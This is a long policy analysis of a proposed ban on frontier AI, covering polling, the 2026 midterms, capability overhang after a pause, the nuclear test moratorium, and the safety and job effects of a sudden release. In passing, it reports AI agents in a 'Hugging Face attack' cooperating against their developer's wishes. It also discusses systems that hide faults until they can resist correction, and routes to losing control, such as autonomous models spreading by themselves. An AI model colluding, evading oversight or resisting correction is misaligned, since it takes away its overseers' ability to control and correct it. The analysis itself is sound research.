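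Medical benefits could do more to weaken support for a ban. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans about AI's likely effect in seven areas, and medical research was the only one in which a majority (57%) expected a positive effect, compared with 19% for the economy. The survey didn't ask whether people would lift a ban to get these benefits. A patient who has heard that a company's unreleased model has designed a treatment for their disease would also feel much more strongly than someone with a general hope for medical progress.

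### What the midterms showed

In the elections of November 3, 2026, voters acted on these opinions where data centres were concerned. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to MacCarthy and Klaus. Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to pause or slow construction, and those states account for more than 40% of planned American capacity, Parekh reports.

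Polls differ on how much voters cared about data centres. In an SSRS survey that Parekh cites, about 56% called data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue. But PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving at most three in ten for all other issues. Both results can be right, because someone can call data centres a major factor, along with grocery prices and several other things, without choosing a candidate because of them.

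Transformer's analysis "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026) fits the second result better. It concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour safety rules did well, but in such a one-sided election a group's record depends heavily on which party's candidates it backed. According to the analysis, strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

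A vote against a data centre is also weak evidence of support for a ban on advanced AI. People can object to the noise, electricity bills or water use and still use a chatbot that runs in another state. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found the same gap among politicians. Candidates of both parties had supported data centre pauses. One of them, Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted a one-year moratorium. But likely Democratic presidential candidates avoided backing Bernie Sanders's call to pause AI itself.

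Even the promises about data centres softened quickly. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had campaigned to block new approvals until the legislature passed safeguards. According to Parekh, she told CNN within days of her landslide win that she did not hate data centres, only the way they had been taking advantage of Texas. She may still keep her promise when she takes office in January, but her quick change of tone suggests that a ban would need more than popularity to last for years.

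### Why rising capability pushes both ways

More capable AI can do more damage, and its failures, such as the Hugging Face attack, are more frightening. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that the perceived harm from uncontrolled AI is rising, which makes a moratorium easier to reconcile with each country's self-interest.

Public opinion has changed less than the technology. In 2023, when the most capable model was GPT-4, about 60% of Americans supported the proposed six-month pause. In 2026, Data for Progress found 68% support for a much stricter bill. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the rise looks modest given how much more AI can do. By April 2026, according to the AI Policy Institute, Anthropic had a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities in widely used software. The Hugging Face attack in July did not produce an obvious surge in concern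 either. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% told the Economist and YouGov in May that AI was moving too fast. In AP-NORC's September poll, after the attack, the figure was 64%. Different methods could explain that difference. An incident in which people died might affect opinion much more.

Rising capability also increases what people give up during a ban. So far, the measurable loss of income would be small. MacCarthy and Klaus cite a Bank of England estimate that AI has added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024. If a ban removed all 0.2 points each year, productivity would be only about 0.6% lower after three years, which few voters would notice. The loss would be much larger if the withheld models could do most office work or develop new drugs, and existing models would make up for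 less of it.

People inside the companies expect such models sooner than the public does. "The AI expectations gap" (Anthropic, October 2026) compared the company's staff with American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. Anthropic's employees know more about the technology, but they also chose to work there and benefit financially if it succeeds.

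People do not campaign for something they do not expect to exist, so at first most of the pressure to deploy would come from companies and investors. If the law allowed internal use, though, a company could show the public what it was missing by announcing a new drug or a mathematical proof and explaining that the model behind it was illegal to sell. A ban on development would leave fewer such examples, at least in the country that imposed it.

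The prospect of military advantage would also create pressure to deploy. Generals and intelligence officials would assess that advantage largely in secret, so the pressure could grow without any change in the polls. Unlike a patient who wants a treatment, they would also face a rival who might get the same capability and use it against them.

### How governments could lose the ability to say no

Public demand for restrictions could also peak after they have stopped being practical. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines this danger. Peter Barnett, one of the MIRI researchers who proposed the Off Switch, assumes that governments may one day want to restrain AI and asks what could prevent them. He describes 15 routes in four groups and judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

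| Group | How governments could lose control | Could they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips spread to unknown places, chip factories multiply, or owners defeat the monitoring | Difficult for the first two; possible for monitoring |
| Limits on training | Better algorithms, new kinds of AI, training spread over many small sites, or failed limits on research | Almost impossible for the first two; difficult for the others |
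| Dangerous models | A developer trains or releases one, or an autonomous one spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, companies gain influence, states refuse inspections, threats of punishment are not credible, or power shifts between countries | Difficult for dependence and shifts in power; possible for the others |

These routes make one another worse. If many chips are missing from the registers, for example, each improvement in algorithms lets their owners do more with them. The sharpest change is in the third group, and it comes when somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Checking large training runs is then no longer enough, and a developer cannot prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could largely automate the research that leads to a more harmful one.

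He gives no timetable. He argues that nobody can recognise a point of no return in advance, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until it exists. The estimates he cites for the annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability range from threefold to sixtyfold. At those rates, a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, after somewhere between about 13 months and a little over four years.

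He bases his claim that the window is closing on current trends. Smugglers and legitimate sellers are spreading chips to more countries, researchers keep publishing better ways to train a model across distant sites, and companies are racing to automate AI research. These trends are real, but his conclusion that they could make restraint impossible is a forecast, and the ratings in the table are his own judgments. His advice to start tracking chips and capabilities now does not depend on exactly when the window closes, because a government that acted a year too late might have no good options left, which would be worse than using some money and effort ten years too early.

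Dependence is the route most relevant to public opinion. Barnett suggests that people may come to rely on AI at work, in the armed forces and as companions, and then oppose any restraint. Americans have not followed this pattern so far. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that they were using AI more but viewing it less favorably, and Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. International comparisons give his idea more support. In Mandate's survey, 65% of Spaniards used a chatbot every week, compared with 47% of Americans and 37% of Britons, and continental Europeans were less likely to see AI as harmful. This could be because heavy use makes people like AI or because people who like AI use it more.

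Barnett's remedy is to let people keep using existing models that are not dangerous, which would make a ban easier to tolerate. S. 5493 would apparently outlaw today's frontier models, so there is good reason to doubt that a law this broad could keep its support for long.

### The third year of a ban

Suppose a ban is in its third year, nothing has gone wrong, and a rival country is said to be ahead. Those years would give people almost no evidence about whether the banned systems were safe, because if nobody has built them, they can't cause a disaster even if they are dangerous. But people often treat the absence of a disaster as proof that the precautions were unnecessary. For example, after programmers had spent years fixing the Year 2000 computer bug, many people concluded that it had been a hoax.

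The polls suggest that most voters would still say they favoured strict rules. A majority did so when Change Research mentioned losing the lead to China, and many people already believe that China is ahead. But voters who rank the economy first would rarely punish a politician for loosening a ban, especially one who replaced it with mandatory testing. The AI Policy Institute results suggest that most of them would prefer testing to a ban. Companies, their creditors and military officials would care far more about the outcome than the average voter and would have better access to Congress.

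The pressure to deploy would therefore probably overcome a strict ban in these conditions, though the ban would be more likely to become a system of tests and licences than to disappear. Social Europe goes further, predicting that a total ban would lose "to lived reality within an election cycle", but Mandate's survey did not test that. A law with no expiry date could outlast its public support, because a president or a determined minority in the Senate could block repeal. A serious accident in the rival country could also revive the fear, although it might just as easily convince officials that they needed stronger AI for defence.

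There is little evidence for this forecast. No country has lived under such a ban, and pollsters have asked only about hypothetical ones. People who accept in a survey that China might take the lead could change their minds after months of reading about Chinese breakthroughs, or after watching a relative wait for a treatment that is available in Shanghai.

Nuclear history offers a partial precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 under a voluntary moratorium with no inspections, which lasted into its third year. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. Fear of a rival can add to the pressure even when the rival is behind. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but the United States turned out to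 have more long-range missiles. Restraint returned only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had badly frightened both governments. The following summer they signed a treaty that banned tests above ground but allowed them underground.

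## Whether capabilities would jump when a ban ends

If pressure to deploy ends a ban, AI might resume its old rate of progress from where it stopped, in which case a three-year ban would delay everything by three years. Or it might jump to roughly where it would have been without the ban, and people would get three years of progress within months.

Whether capabilities would jump when a ban ends depends on the size of the overhang. *Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, defines overhang as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the law allowed it. Because the gains must be quick, a laboratory that needs three years to make up three lost years has no overhang, even if it has saved many good ideas.

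### Finished models, chips and methods

A company can accumulate finished models, chips or methods during a ban, and it can use some of them much faster than others.

A company could release finished models the fastest, within days of the ban ending, because it has already trained them. It would also have plenty of chips to run them on. By one estimate, in a comment on the AI Impacts post, GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run, so the training chips alone could have run about 1,250 copies. That number grows with model size, because a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run.

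Chips take longer to turn into capability, because a developer has to plan a training run, carry it out over weeks or months and test the result. Some of the benefit would come sooner, since a company with more chips can let an existing model work longer on each problem, try several answers and check them.

Methods are the easiest to keep during a ban because they need no electricity, never wear out, and inspectors cannot confiscate them. But developers still have to find out which ones work at full scale.

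A simple formula combines the chips and the methods:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of operations in a training run. Algorithmic efficiency starts at 1 when the ban begins. If better methods raise it to 10, a run of 10²⁶ operations produces a model that would have taken 10²⁷ operations with the old methods.

A ban on release lets companies keep buying chips, improving their methods, and using both to train new models. If the law instead forbids training new frontier models, companies can still buy chips and look for better methods with small experiments.

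Under a compute ceiling, by contrast, developers can apply each new method to training runs just below the ceiling, so the public benefits from better methods during the ban and only the chips accumulate. This is true only if the ceiling is close to the current frontier. Under MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, training methods would have to become 100 times more efficient before a new legal model could match one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today.

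A moratorium on data centres, such as S. 4214, directly limits physical compute but lets companies release whatever they train, so little unreleased capability builds up. MIRI's draft treaty restricts training, chips and research.

### A three-year ban in numbers

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much these differences matter. If, without a ban, algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold a year and the compute in the largest training runs tripled every year, effective compute would grow 18-fold a year, or about 5,800-fold in three years.

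Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, it would rise by about 42 points in three years. If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points, each one adds about 11.

Suppose that under a ban on training, companies keep spending the same amount on chips, while the price of computation halves every two and a half years. Methods improve threefold a year instead of sixfold, because researchers cannot test them at full scale. Under the broadest ban, a little progress would still occur.

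| What the law forbids | Growth in available compute | Growth in efficiency | Gain waiting at the end | When the public gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release only | 27-fold | 216-fold | 42 points | Within days |
| Training any new frontier model | 2.3-fold | 27-fold | 20 points | Perhaps within a year |
| Training above a ceiling near today's frontier | 2.3-fold | Already in use | 4 points | Within months |
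| Training, new chips and research | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 3 points | Within months |

Under a ban on release alone, the record score would jump 42 points almost as soon as the ban ended, from the 174 that Claude Fable 5.2 set in November 2026 to 216. By comparison, at 14 points a year, the record has risen only about 30 points since OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. The companies' own staff would notice no jump, because they would have worked with each new model in turn.

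Research might slow, though, because a company that could not sell its new models would have less money for chips and staff. At half the usual pace, the jump would be 21 points. If AI instead kept research moving at the pace METR found at Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier pace, the jump would be about 80 points.

Capabilities could also jump by more than 20 points at the end of a ban on training if investors bet that the ban would end and kept buying chips. With 27 times the compute instead of 2.3 times, the jump would be 32 points.

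Even if companies caught up quickly, AI would be less advanced than it would have been without the ban. Suppose companies took one year to gain the 20 points and then returned to 14 points a year. They would reach a score of 216 about five and a half years after the ban began instead of three, a delay of about two and a half years. AI would improve about 40% faster than usual during the catch-up year. If the companies needed only three months to catch up, AI would improve almost six times as fast as usual during those months, and the delay would shrink to a little under two years.

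### The argument that a pause would backfire

*Pause For Thought* explains the worry using a six-month pause. Researchers would have fewer big models to test new methods on, so those methods might improve slightly more slowly, but chips would improve as fast as ever. When the pause ended, every company would rush to build models that used six months of progress at once. Gradual progress lets developers find and fix faults while their systems are still relatively simple. After a jump, they would face a system far more powerful than anything they had seen. If that is right, a short pause would gain nothing and would make progress sudden instead of steady.

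Governments could try to soften the jump by lifting the restrictions in steps, but Nora Belrose doubted that they would manage it. *Pause For Thought* quotes her prediction that countries outside the pause would start to catch up and that political pressure would build to end the pause as soon as possible. Matthew Barnett feared that a long pause would need ever harsher enforcement, and thought that it would otherwise collapse and release the overhang.

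Separate improvements can multiply into a very large increase in effective compute. Suppose three generations of chips appear during a three-year pause, each four times as fast as the last, so that the final one is 64 times as fast as today's. If methods also improve 64-fold and companies double their spending on the largest training run every year, the first run after the pause could use about 33,000 times as much effective compute as the last one before it (64 × 64 × 8).

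But three fourfold improvements in three years would be far faster than the usual progress in chips. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, chips contribute a factor of only 2.3 and the total falls to about 1,200. That would still equal about 34 points on the scale above. Most of that gain comes from assuming that methods would improve almost as fast as usual and that companies, after three years without a new model to sell, would spend eight times as much on a single run.

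### Why catching up might take years

Critics of the overhang argument doubt these assumptions. Companies pay for chips, research and staff because they expect to build better models. If the law forbids those models, chip designers have less reason to develop faster chips, manufacturers have less reason to expand, and fewer students enter the field. Some of the work also has to happen in order. Manufacturers must build a factory before they can make chips in it, and a bigger budget shortens construction only a little.

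The strength of this effect depends on what stays legal and how long the ban lasts. If a ban covered only the largest training runs, people would go on using existing models and companies would still need chips to run them. A ban of a year or two would hardly change anyone's choice of career. A short, narrow ban would therefore do little to slow the growth of an overhang, though the overhang would also have less time to grow. A long ban that investors expected to last would slow it much more.

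The most important uncertainty is how much developers learn from practice. AI Impacts asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had done an equally large training run in 2018. If developers can skip intermediate runs, a huge run straight after a ban will work well and they will catch up to where they would have been without it, but if they have to learn from each run before attempting a larger one, they will resume progress at about the old rate.

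AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between, but doesn't say where. It does expect a run of 10²⁸ operations to go better if the developer has done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. In the example above, a company that had kept buying chips throughout the ban would have to make its next run 27 times as large as its last. Normally it would get there in three steps, correcting its mistakes after each one.

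Whether capabilities would jump also affects competition. A laboratory that stops while its rivals continue loses its lead permanently if its progress only resumes at the old rate, but it may regain the lead soon after the ban ends if it can catch up.

New models bring in revenue, attract investors and talented researchers, produce data about how people use them, and help with research. A company that trained nothing for three years would lose all of this as well as practice, so AI Impacts considers a complete catch-up even less realistic than the need for practice alone suggests.

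That assessment dates from 2023, and AI has since become much better at AI research. During a ban, a company would lack the newer models it would otherwise have trained, but it could use its older ones to write code, run small experiments and plan the first big training run in detail. Those models could also replace some of the staff who had left. The loss of experience would therefore probably slow a company less now than in 2023.

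A ban that covers only release hardly interferes with a company's practice at training models. The company can still train a larger model every year, and it loses only what it would have learned from customers.

An overhang causes a jump only if the law suddenly stops applying or companies find a way around it. AI Impacts lists several ways this could happen. The ban might expire, or somebody might declare its conditions met. Politicians might repeal it after a "Sputnik moment", an alarming success by a rival, such as the Soviet satellite launch of 1957. A court might also strike it down. That is a real possibility for S. 5493, whose definitions are vague for a criminal law, and neither officials nor companies could choose the date of the ruling.

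Some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas, would not create an overhang, because they leave nothing for companies to use all at once later. AI Impacts therefore calls it "far too strong" to say that slowing AI would be bad for safety because of overhang.

### Overhang in other technologies

If technologies usually catch up after a pause, there should be examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for them in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The graphs came from a Santa Fe Institute database of 135 entries, most showing cost and production over time, and from 21 case studies of whether progress had ever been sudden.

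A match had to show a clear upward trend, a pause caused by something outside the technology, and then rapid growth back towards the trend. An important input, such as engines for cars, also had to keep improving during the pause. The researcher separately considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed.

The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947 because the war had moved industry to other work. Significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first set the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. From 1963, speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again.

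Optical cables returned to their old trend after a pause, but the cause was technical. Engineers had to make three changes at once to reach the next generation of cables, whereas earlier generations had mostly needed one. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as new designs replaced ones that had reached their limits. Both cases are weak evidence about what happens when a government stops a technology and then allows it again.

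Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, is a closer comparison for a legal ban on AI. American industry improved greatly in those years, so brewers and distillers might have sold much cheaper drinks once the ban ended. The researcher found no usable figures for production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

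AI Impacts concluded that when a ban ends, AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one than jump, for three reasons. First, governments seldom lift restrictions completely. When scientists ended their 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments, for example, they adopted strict guidelines in its place. Second, bans drive away investors and staff, and staff return more slowly than investors. Third, a ban on an important product reduces demand for its inputs, and AI companies are among the main buyers of advanced chips. Jet engines, by contrast, kept improving whatever happened to racing cars, because racing cars made up almost none of their market.

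One critic on the AI Impacts blog objects that many technologies are a poor comparison for AI. Their progress depends mainly on research into the technology itself, so after a pause there is no outside progress to catch up with. AI may depend more on compute, which will keep getting cheaper even if governments pause frontier AI. This objection is strong, though less so against a ban that also restricts chip making.

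The search is also less thorough than several hundred graphs might suggest, because few of them include a pause with an outside cause. If five technologies had gone through such a pause and none had fully caught up, the true chance of a full catch-up could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate all five would fail to catch up fully about 5% of the time.

Wars make the few relevant cases harder to interpret. The United States built far more warships after the naval treaty limits lapsed at the end of 1936 than before, but it was soon fighting a world war, so the increase may not reflect an overhang.

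### The nuclear test moratorium

The nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958 shows more clearly what can happen when a ban ends overnight. President Eisenhower announced in August 1958 that the United States would stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries then hurried to carry out more tests before talks opened on October 31, as Burr and Montford explain in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives the number of tests in each year:

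| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |

If the Soviet Union had kept testing at its 1958 rate, it would have carried out 136 tests in the next four years. It actually carried out 138, all in the last 16 months, so by this measure it caught up completely. The United States did not catch up, because it carried out only 106 tests in those four years and would have carried out 218 even at its average rate for 1957 and 1958.

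The Soviet test series that began in September 1961 had no gradual build-up. The foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), a history by a scientist who helped run the American tests, counts 45 explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. The table's total for 1961 is higher, probably in part because American instruments missed some of the smaller explosions.

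The explosions were also much bigger than before. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) reports that the 24 atmospheric tests at that Arctic site in 1958 had a combined yield of 16.2 megatons, while another 24 in the autumn of 1961 yielded 86.2 megatons. One bomb accounted for more than half of the 1961 total. Official Russian publications give its yield as 50 megatons, Khalturin and colleagues prefer 58, and the foreword to Ogle's book gives 63.

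The Soviet Union could resume testing so quickly because it had prepared during the moratorium, when it built a large new testing area at Novaya Zemlya for bombs of up to about 100 megatons. Khrushchev announced his decision to resume at a Kremlin meeting in July 1961, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. The physicist Andrei Sakharov was the only person there who openly objected, and he then helped with the preparations. Within a week of the first explosion, the United States Intelligence Board's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) judged that Khrushchev had probably decided in late July, after many months of work at the test sites.

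The United States had taken apart most of its testing equipment in Nevada and the Pacific. It could resume underground tests quickly, but President Kennedy did not plan to begin a new atmospheric series until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet one had started. Political caution caused some of that delay, but the foreword to Ogle also calls the return to testing "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly".

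Before the testing moratorium, an American government working group expected the country's laboratories to decline. It wrote, in a document the State Department has published, that the speed of the decline would depend on how long testing stopped and whether staff thought it had stopped for good. AI laboratories would presumably decline in the same way under a ban.

The burst of Soviet tests brought smaller gains in capability than the number of explosions suggests. In a March 1962 speech (The White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962), Kennedy said that the tests had included novel designs and brought substantial gains, especially in powerful warheads light enough for existing missiles, but had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority. He expected much of the benefit to come later, as Soviet scientists spent two or three years analysing the data. Weapons designers still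 had to learn from one series of tests before they could make the most of the next, and AI developers may similarly have to learn from one training run before attempting a larger one.

The moratorium stopped the explosions, but countries could still design bombs and build test sites. A ban on releasing AI would also allow preparation, and companies could even finish the models. A treaty that limited only large training runs would be closer to the moratorium, since a country could prepare its data centres, data and methods, then start a large run the day it withdrew.

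Kennedy rejected another moratorium without inspections, partly because he thought a free society could not copy the Soviet approach. The government had considered keeping its laboratories ready in case the Soviets broke an agreement, but top scientists would not spend years preparing experiments that might never happen. AI companies would have the same difficulty under a strict ban on training. If only release were banned, they could keep their best researchers busy training and using new models until the ban ended.

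## What a sudden release could do to safety and to the economy

After a three-year ban on release, companies could put three years of progress on sale within days. People would end up with much the same AI models as they would have without the ban, but they would have had no practice with the weaker ones in between. Most of the risk of a sudden release comes from that lack of practice. No ban on this scale has ever ended, so the evidence comes from incidents at AI companies, economic models and the history of slower technological change.

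### Why a sudden release could be more dangerous

Tests before release tend to miss rare faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in ten million conversations. Testers who hold 100,000 conversations with it have about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. If the public then holds 100 million conversations a day, the fault will appear about ten times on the first day. When companies release models gradually, a fault like this often turns up first in a weaker model, where it does less damage and the developer can study it before building the next one. After a ban, the public would first encounter it in a model several generations stronger.

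People who defend computer systems would also have less time to prepare. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes how Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, disrupted cybersecurity worldwide in 2026 by showing that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. A model that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, but repairing a flaw takes longer than exploiting it. The software's maker has to write and test a patch, and then millions of customers have to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. A ban on release would keep such a model from most defenders as well as most attackers, and both groups would get it on the same day when the ban ended.

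Amodei expects biological risks to follow soon, and gradual release may not help much against them. Barnett and Scher doubt that society can protect itself by investing heavily in defences, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. If they are right, a model that helps people make such weapons is too dangerous to release, even gradually.

Companies might also cut their testing short to be first on the market. Customers would be choosing among several new models at once, and a company that spent two more months on tests could lose them to a rival. The temptation to skip tests would be much stronger after a ban on training, because every company would start its first large run at about the same time, whereas a ban only on release would have given companies years to test their finished models in private.

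Finally, many new systems would start to interact at once. If six companies each released an AI agent on the same day, there would be 15 pairs of agents that had never dealt with each other in public. Thousands of copies of each might trade, negotiate and edit the same software. If the companies instead released one agent every two months, each new agent would join others whose behavior people already knew. This is the most speculative of the dangers. The agents in the Hugging Face attack cooperated against their developer's wishes, but they all came from one company.

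### The argument for releasing models step by step

OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a person, to arrive in a single leap. On that view, the best a company can do is practise by treating each early system as more dangerous than it looks. This is why OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, a 2019 language model that was weak by current standards.

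OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company changed its mind. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and it thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Under a policy it calls "iterative deployment", the company releases a model, watches what people do with it, fixes what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next model. Schools, courts and employers can also adapt to each system while it is still fairly weak.

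*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety plan by Google DeepMind researchers, also relies on gradual progress. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump as long as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually. Under this assumption, the researchers can design protections for systems somewhat stronger than today's, without having to protect against arbitrarily capable ones.

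A ban could undermine this assumption. When a ban on release ended, only people outside the companies would see a jump. But if a ban had stopped training while companies kept buying chips, progress after it ended might be sudden even for the developers.

Critics doubt that gradual release is as safe as OpenAI suggests. Miles Brundage, who used to lead the company's policy research, argued that its statement shifts the burden of proof, so that OpenAI would release a model unless there were incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that the company's plan for controlling superintelligence rests on unproven assumptions and that OpenAI should have to prove them. In an earlier statement about AGI, OpenAI conceded that the risks of continuous deployment could come to outweigh the benefits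 if releases helped malicious actors, disrupted the economy or accelerated an unsafe race.

Supporters of gradual release sometimes overlook that developers can learn from a model's faults only if people notice and survive them. A developer can learn from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it may not get a second chance with a system that hides its faults until it is strong enough to resist correction. Gradual release reduces the harm from faults that people notice, but nobody knows how much it helps with hidden ones.

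### What a ban could buy, and what it could not prevent

Supporters of a ban reply that years of safety research would be worth far more than practice with weaker models. The economist Li Gan tries to quantify this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project thinks this period would last about 18 months at full speed, and Gan adopts its example of a 75% chance that humans would irreversibly lose control of AI during it.

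In Gan's model there are two sources of danger. One is the act of advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows. The other is the continued operation of the systems that already exist, which adds some danger every month. A pause in development stops the first but not the second, so another month of waiting reduces the total danger only if:

safety knowledge gained in the month × danger still ahead > danger of waiting for the month

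Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability is a hazard of 1.386. At the start of the period, a month of ordinary safety research reduces all later danger by about 8.6%, which lowers the hazard by 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.12. Running the first models adds only 0.002, because they are not very dangerous, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. By the sixteenth month, running the current model adds more hazard than another month of research removes, because the model is dangerous and little of the danger still lies ahead.

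If developers paused for a year at the start and moved their research compute into safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 15%. If half of what they learned became useless as models advanced, the probability would fall only to about 31%. If the safety research achieved nothing and developers had no more compute after the pause than before it, the pause would slightly increase the danger.

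The 15% figure assumes that developers resume at their old pace, so it leaves out any rush at the end. In a variant that starts six weeks later, they return to full research effort with the extra compute gained in the meantime, and the probability is 20%. Catching up quickly can reduce the danger in Gan's model, because the company spends fewer months running each risky system. But Gan assumes that an advance is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year. If haste makes each advance more dangerous, which is the worry about overhang, a rush could cancel some or all of the benefit. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan calls the magnitudes judgments, not estimates.

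In the model, a pause helps only if companies stop advancing their systems, spend the time on safety, and start the pause before those systems are very dangerous. A ban on release alone does not guarantee any of this, because companies could keep advancing their systems internally and would do more safety research only if they chose to or another law required it.

A ban on release would also do nothing about harm from models that never leave the company, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The same week, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a related case, in which a limited group inside the company used a model trained to work on long tasks. Such a model has more opportunities to do something nobody wanted because it keeps trying for so long. It failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered, so the company suspended access, built new tests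 and a system that monitors the whole course of a task, and then restored limited access.

OpenAI concluded from the incident that iterative deployment works. The incident does support the claim that real use reveals faults that tests miss. But a small group of employees found these faults without any public release, which suggests that companies could also keep learning during a ban. They could not learn from internal use how criminals would misuse a model, or how it would affect a lonely teenager, because their own engineers are a poor sample of the public. The risk from a sudden release would therefore be lowest for faults that show up in the company's own work and highest for deliberate misuse.

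### The same job losses in three years or in one quarter

Barnett and Scher list slower disruption of society as one advantage of a halt. A sudden release when the halt ends could remove that advantage. The effect on jobs depends mainly on how quickly people who lose their jobs can find new ones.

Suppose the withheld models would eliminate the jobs of 6% of the American labour force, or about ten million people, and that unemployment is 3.8% when the ban ends. Suppose also that 22% of unemployed people find a job each month. This was the average in the United States from 2010 to 2019, according to Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute. The 6% is purely illustrative. The number of extra unemployed people then changes as follows:

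extra unemployed next month = 0.78 × extra unemployed this month + new job losses

If the job losses are spread evenly over three years, 0.17% of the labour force loses work each month, and extra unemployment settles at about 0.8 percentage points (0.17 ÷ 0.22). If the losses all happen in one quarter, 2% loses work each month, and extra unemployment reaches 2 percentage points in the first month, 3.6 in the second and 4.8 in the third.

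In both cases, people who lose their jobs are out of work for about four and a half months on average. The faster release concentrates the hardship but doesn't add to it, as long as finding a job gets no harder when millions of people are looking at once. That is unlikely. Suppose instead that employers can take on at most 0.25% of the labour force each month beyond their normal hiring. The slower losses never reach this limit, while the faster ones far exceed it:

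| | Over three years | In one quarter |
|---|---|---|
| New job losses each month | 0.17% of the labour force | 2% of the labour force |
| Peak unemployment if hiring keeps up | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Peak unemployment if hiring is limited | 4.6% | 9.3% |
| Unemployment one year after the release, if hiring is limited | 4.5% | About 7% |
| Average time out of work, if hiring is limited | 4.5 months | About 12 months |

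In this example, most of the harm comes from the limit on hiring, which hardly changes peak unemployment but makes the typical spell of unemployment more than twice as long. The example leaves out new kinds of work, falling wages and people who give up looking for work, any of which could change these numbers considerably.

### When people cannot retrain fast enough

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, builds a fuller model around a similar limit. He assumes that AI eventually automates 35% of labour tasks and that a tenth of this change has already happened at the start, then varies only the speed of adoption. The economy takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption on the slower path and 4.4 years on the faster one.

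Displaced workers have to retrain or otherwise adjust before they can take a new job, and the places, instructors and advisers are limited. If U is the number of people who are adjusting and Z is the most the system can handle in a year:

people who finish in a year = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26U/Z))

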